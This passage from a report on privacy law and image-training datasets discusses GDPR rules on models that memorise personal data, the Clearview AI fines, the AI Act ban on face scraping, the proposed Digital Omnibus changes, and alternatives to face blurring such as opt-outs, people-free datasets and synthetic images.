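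Stable Diffusion would have trouble meeting this standard, because researchers have made it produce near-copies of training images. A CLIP model that reliably matches a private person's photo to their name also seems to reveal personal data, even though it doesn't generate images.

The opinion also covers models that were trained unlawfully. If such a model still contains personal data, authorities must decide case by case whether the violation makes its later use unlawful. A company that deploys someone else's model should check where the training data came from and whether an authority or court has found a violation. If the developer can show that the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the violation should not affect that use. This gives developers a good reason to prevent memorization, but it may also leave a person whose photo was used unlawfully with no claim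 concerning the resulting model.

### Clearview AI and the ban on scraping faces

Data protection authorities have applied the GDPR to scraped photos of people in several decisions against Clearview AI. This American company gathered more than 30 billion images and sold a service that matches a face to the web pages where it appears. Authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. They found that Clearview had no legal basis for collecting the photos and turning them into biometric data.

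Clearview answered that it had no office or customers in the EU and that the GDPR did not apply to it. France added a €5.2 million penalty in 2023 because the company had sent no proof of compliance. In Britain, a tribunal overturned a £7.5 million fine in 2023, ruling that the regulator lacked jurisdiction, but a higher tribunal largely sided with the regulator on that question in October 2025. Regulators can therefore find it hard to punish even a clear violation when the company is abroad.

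The Clearview decisions establish that the public availability of photos is not a sufficient defence. Clearview's whole purpose was to identify people, so the decisions do not show that training an object classifier on the same photos is illegal.

The EU's AI Act now more directly bans what Clearview did. Since February 2025, it has been illegal to sell or use an AI system that creates or expands a face-recognition database through untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or security camera footage. The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The European Commission's guidance excludes scraping for models that generate fictitious people, because these models do not recognise anyone. The ban therefore does not cover ordinary training on CommonPool, but a user who used the published face boxes to crop faces for a recognition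 database would probably violate it.

### The proposed GDPR changes in late 2026

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend several digital laws. It would add Article 88c to the GDPR, stating that developers may rely on legitimate interest to process personal data for AI. In April 2026 Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that the Council, which represents national governments, had explicitly opposed the article in a draft. In June Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) described a compromise text that still left the article out.

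On 21 October the Council announced a new position, which restored the AI article and renumbered it 88bis (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Under its main terms, as described in *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), developers could process personal data for AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent, and people would keep their right to object. Sensitive data could be present only incidentally. A company that found any would have to delete it or, if that were technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

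The Council kept the existing definition of personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that governments had opposed the Commission's narrower definition since February. But the Council added an article on pseudonymised data, in which codes or other substitutes replace names and other direct identifiers. Such data would not be personal for a recipient who can't work out who the people are. The article would not help users of CommonPool, because they receive the captions and links to the original images.

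Two days after the vote, the Vienna campaign group noyb responded critically in *AI* (2026). Its leader, the lawyer Max Schrems, calls the change a "digital expropriation of Europeans". Noyb argues that companies could use decades of personal data, including from people who were never their customers, because the text assumes that the companies' interest prevails. It adds that the safeguards in the article already exist elsewhere in the GDPR.

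Noyb and Cornelißen disagree about which of the three conditions the new article would settle. Cornelißen reads it as confirming only that AI development can be a legitimate interest. Developers would still have to show that the processing is necessary and weigh their interest against people's rights, so the article would mostly put current practice into law. Noyb believes the article would also settle that balance. Noyb's point about the safeguards is sound on either reading, because the right to object is already law.

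Noyb also says that Germany supported the position. But Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany voted against it, along with Austria and Estonia, partly because Germany wanted an impact assessment first.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to agree its own position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the Council and the Commission. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026) found Parliament's political camps still far apart in October. In November, a coalition including the French human rights league LDH urged legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights for simplification, in *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026).

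### Five alternatives to blurring

Dataset builders can also reduce exposure by leaving pictures out or replacing them.

| Method | What it removes | Main cost | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-outs and deletion requests | Entries that people find and report | The time of the people affected | People knowing that they are in the dataset |
| Crawler instructions | Whole websites, folders or single images | Loss of harmless images too | Site owners' settings and obedient crawlers |
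| Dropping images with people | Most faces and bodies | Little or no knowledge of what people look like | An accurate person detector |
| Licensed or consented images | Images without permission | Payment and checking | Permission that covers the person shown |
| Synthetic images | Real photos from the new training set | Computing time and some accuracy | The data behind the image generator |

#### Opt-outs and deletion requests

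Hugging Face, which hosts CommonPool's table, works with a tool from Spawning AI that lets people search for their information and ask for its removal. Hong and colleagues doubt that this amounts to meaningful consent, because people must first suspect that they are in the dataset. The GDPR gives people a right to have data erased in many situations. But a dataset builder who has no need to identify the people in the pictures does not have to do so, so the person asking for erasure must usually supply the link or the photo.

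A successful request deletes one row from the next version of the table. If the same picture appears at another web address, it has its own row, which stays. Copies that others have already downloaded also stay, because they are separate files. The GDPR requires a publisher to take reasonable steps to tell others about an erasure, but a publisher that lets anyone download a table may not know whom to tell.

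Removing a photo's influence from a trained model is even harder. Training changes the model's numbers slightly after each batch of pictures, and every change depends on the ones before it, so no part of the file belongs to a single photo and can be deleted separately. The sure way to remove a photo's influence is to train again without it, which for DataComp's largest model takes about 41,000 processor-hours. Researchers are developing "unlearning" methods that need less computation, but the EDPB's 2026 draft still says that personal data cannot easily be deleted from a trained model. Authorities can order a developer to delete the whole model, as the US Federal Trade Commission did in 2021 with the photo app Everalbum, which had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition.

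#### Crawler instructions

One short robots.txt file can keep millions of pictures away from crawlers that follow it, and following it takes them little effort. But the site's owner controls the file, so people whose photos are on someone else's site can't edit it. Hong and colleagues also note that the protocol is not legally enforceable. Under the EDPB's draft, however, ignoring it would count against a developer in Europe.

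Another weakness is that CommonPool's download tool ignores changes made to robots.txt after Common Crawl's visit, though Common Crawl itself obeyed the files it found. The tool does obey tags on individual images, which blocked about 51,000 downloads in the auditors' sample, or 0.4% of the links. A site owner who has since updated robots.txt must therefore also tag every image. Even then, the site still has to send the file, because the tool requests the whole image before it obeys the tag.

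#### Dropping every image that contains a person

In 2021 Yuki Asano and colleagues at the University of Oxford built PASS, a set of training images without people. They took Flickr photos whose licence requires only credit to the photographer, and used software to discard those with faces or bodies. Annotators then checked the rest for people the software had missed and for other personal information. About 1.4 million photos remained, slightly more than in the core ImageNet dataset.

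The team trained self-supervised models on PASS and compared them with models trained on ImageNet, on ImageNet without people and on a collection of scenes. When the team kept the trained networks fixed, the PASS models gave the best results on 8 of 13 tests. After further training to detect and outline objects in COCO, they scored within about one point of the ImageNet models. They were worse at classifying ImageNet's own pictures, as expected, because they had not been trained on them.

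More surprisingly, models pretrained on PASS did about as well at human pose estimation as models pretrained on ImageNet. The PASS models first learned general features such as edges, textures and shapes, then learned about bodies from labelled photos of people. That second step still requires collecting pictures of people, but far fewer of them.

The result also matters legally, because a developer who can train a good object recogniser without pictures of people will find it harder to argue that scraping such pictures is necessary.

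CommonPool is large enough for the same approach. Removing every image in which its detector marked a face would leave around 9.6 billion images, almost seven times the size of DataComp-1B. Roughly 2% of these would show a clearly visible face that the detector had missed. Others would show people from behind, or résumés and letters that contain no portrait. Annotators could find such images in PASS, but they could not check billions of images.

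A CLIP model trained without images of people would learn little about words such as "nurse" or "wedding", and an image generator could not draw people properly. PASS tested neither type of model, so its results support removing images of people mainly for image-only training.

#### Licensed and consented images

Openly licensed photos can be enough to train a good image generator. CommonCanvas (Gokaslan and colleagues, 2023) used about 70 million Creative Commons photos with software-generated captions, roughly 3% as many image-caption pairs as LAION's two-billion-pair dataset. Human judges still rated the largest model's pictures comparable to those of Stable Diffusion 2.

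But Prabhu and Birhane's objection to Creative Commons licences applies here too, since the person in the photo may not have agreed. Stock agencies can offer more protection because they usually require a signed release from recognisable people in pictures sold for advertising, though older releases may not mention AI training. Collecting new photos with specific consent gives the strongest protection, but at the price per image Sony paid for its FHIBE test set, it is realistic only for test sets and small training sets.

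#### Synthetic images

The EDPB asks developers to consider synthetic data before collecting personal data. Synthetic images can work well for training. In *Learning Vision from Models Rivals Learning Vision from Data* (2023), researchers at Google and MIT trained a self-supervised model on about 600 million generated images. It classified ImageNet pictures about as accurately as OpenAI's CLIP. But *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training* (2023) found generated images slightly less effective than real ones for CLIP-style training and much less effective for training ordinary classifiers.

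The images in the first of these studies came from Stable Diffusion, which had learned from LAION's scraped photos. The new training set contains no downloaded pictures of people, but the generator's developers had used such pictures to train it, and it can occasionally reproduce one it has memorized. A developer can avoid this by using a generator trained on licensed images or images without people. Developers can also train models on abstract patterns drawn by short computer programs, which requires no photos. In 2022 Manel Baradad and colleagues at MIT used 21,000 such programs and closed 38% of the remaining gap in accuracy between models trained on generated patterns and models trained on real photos.
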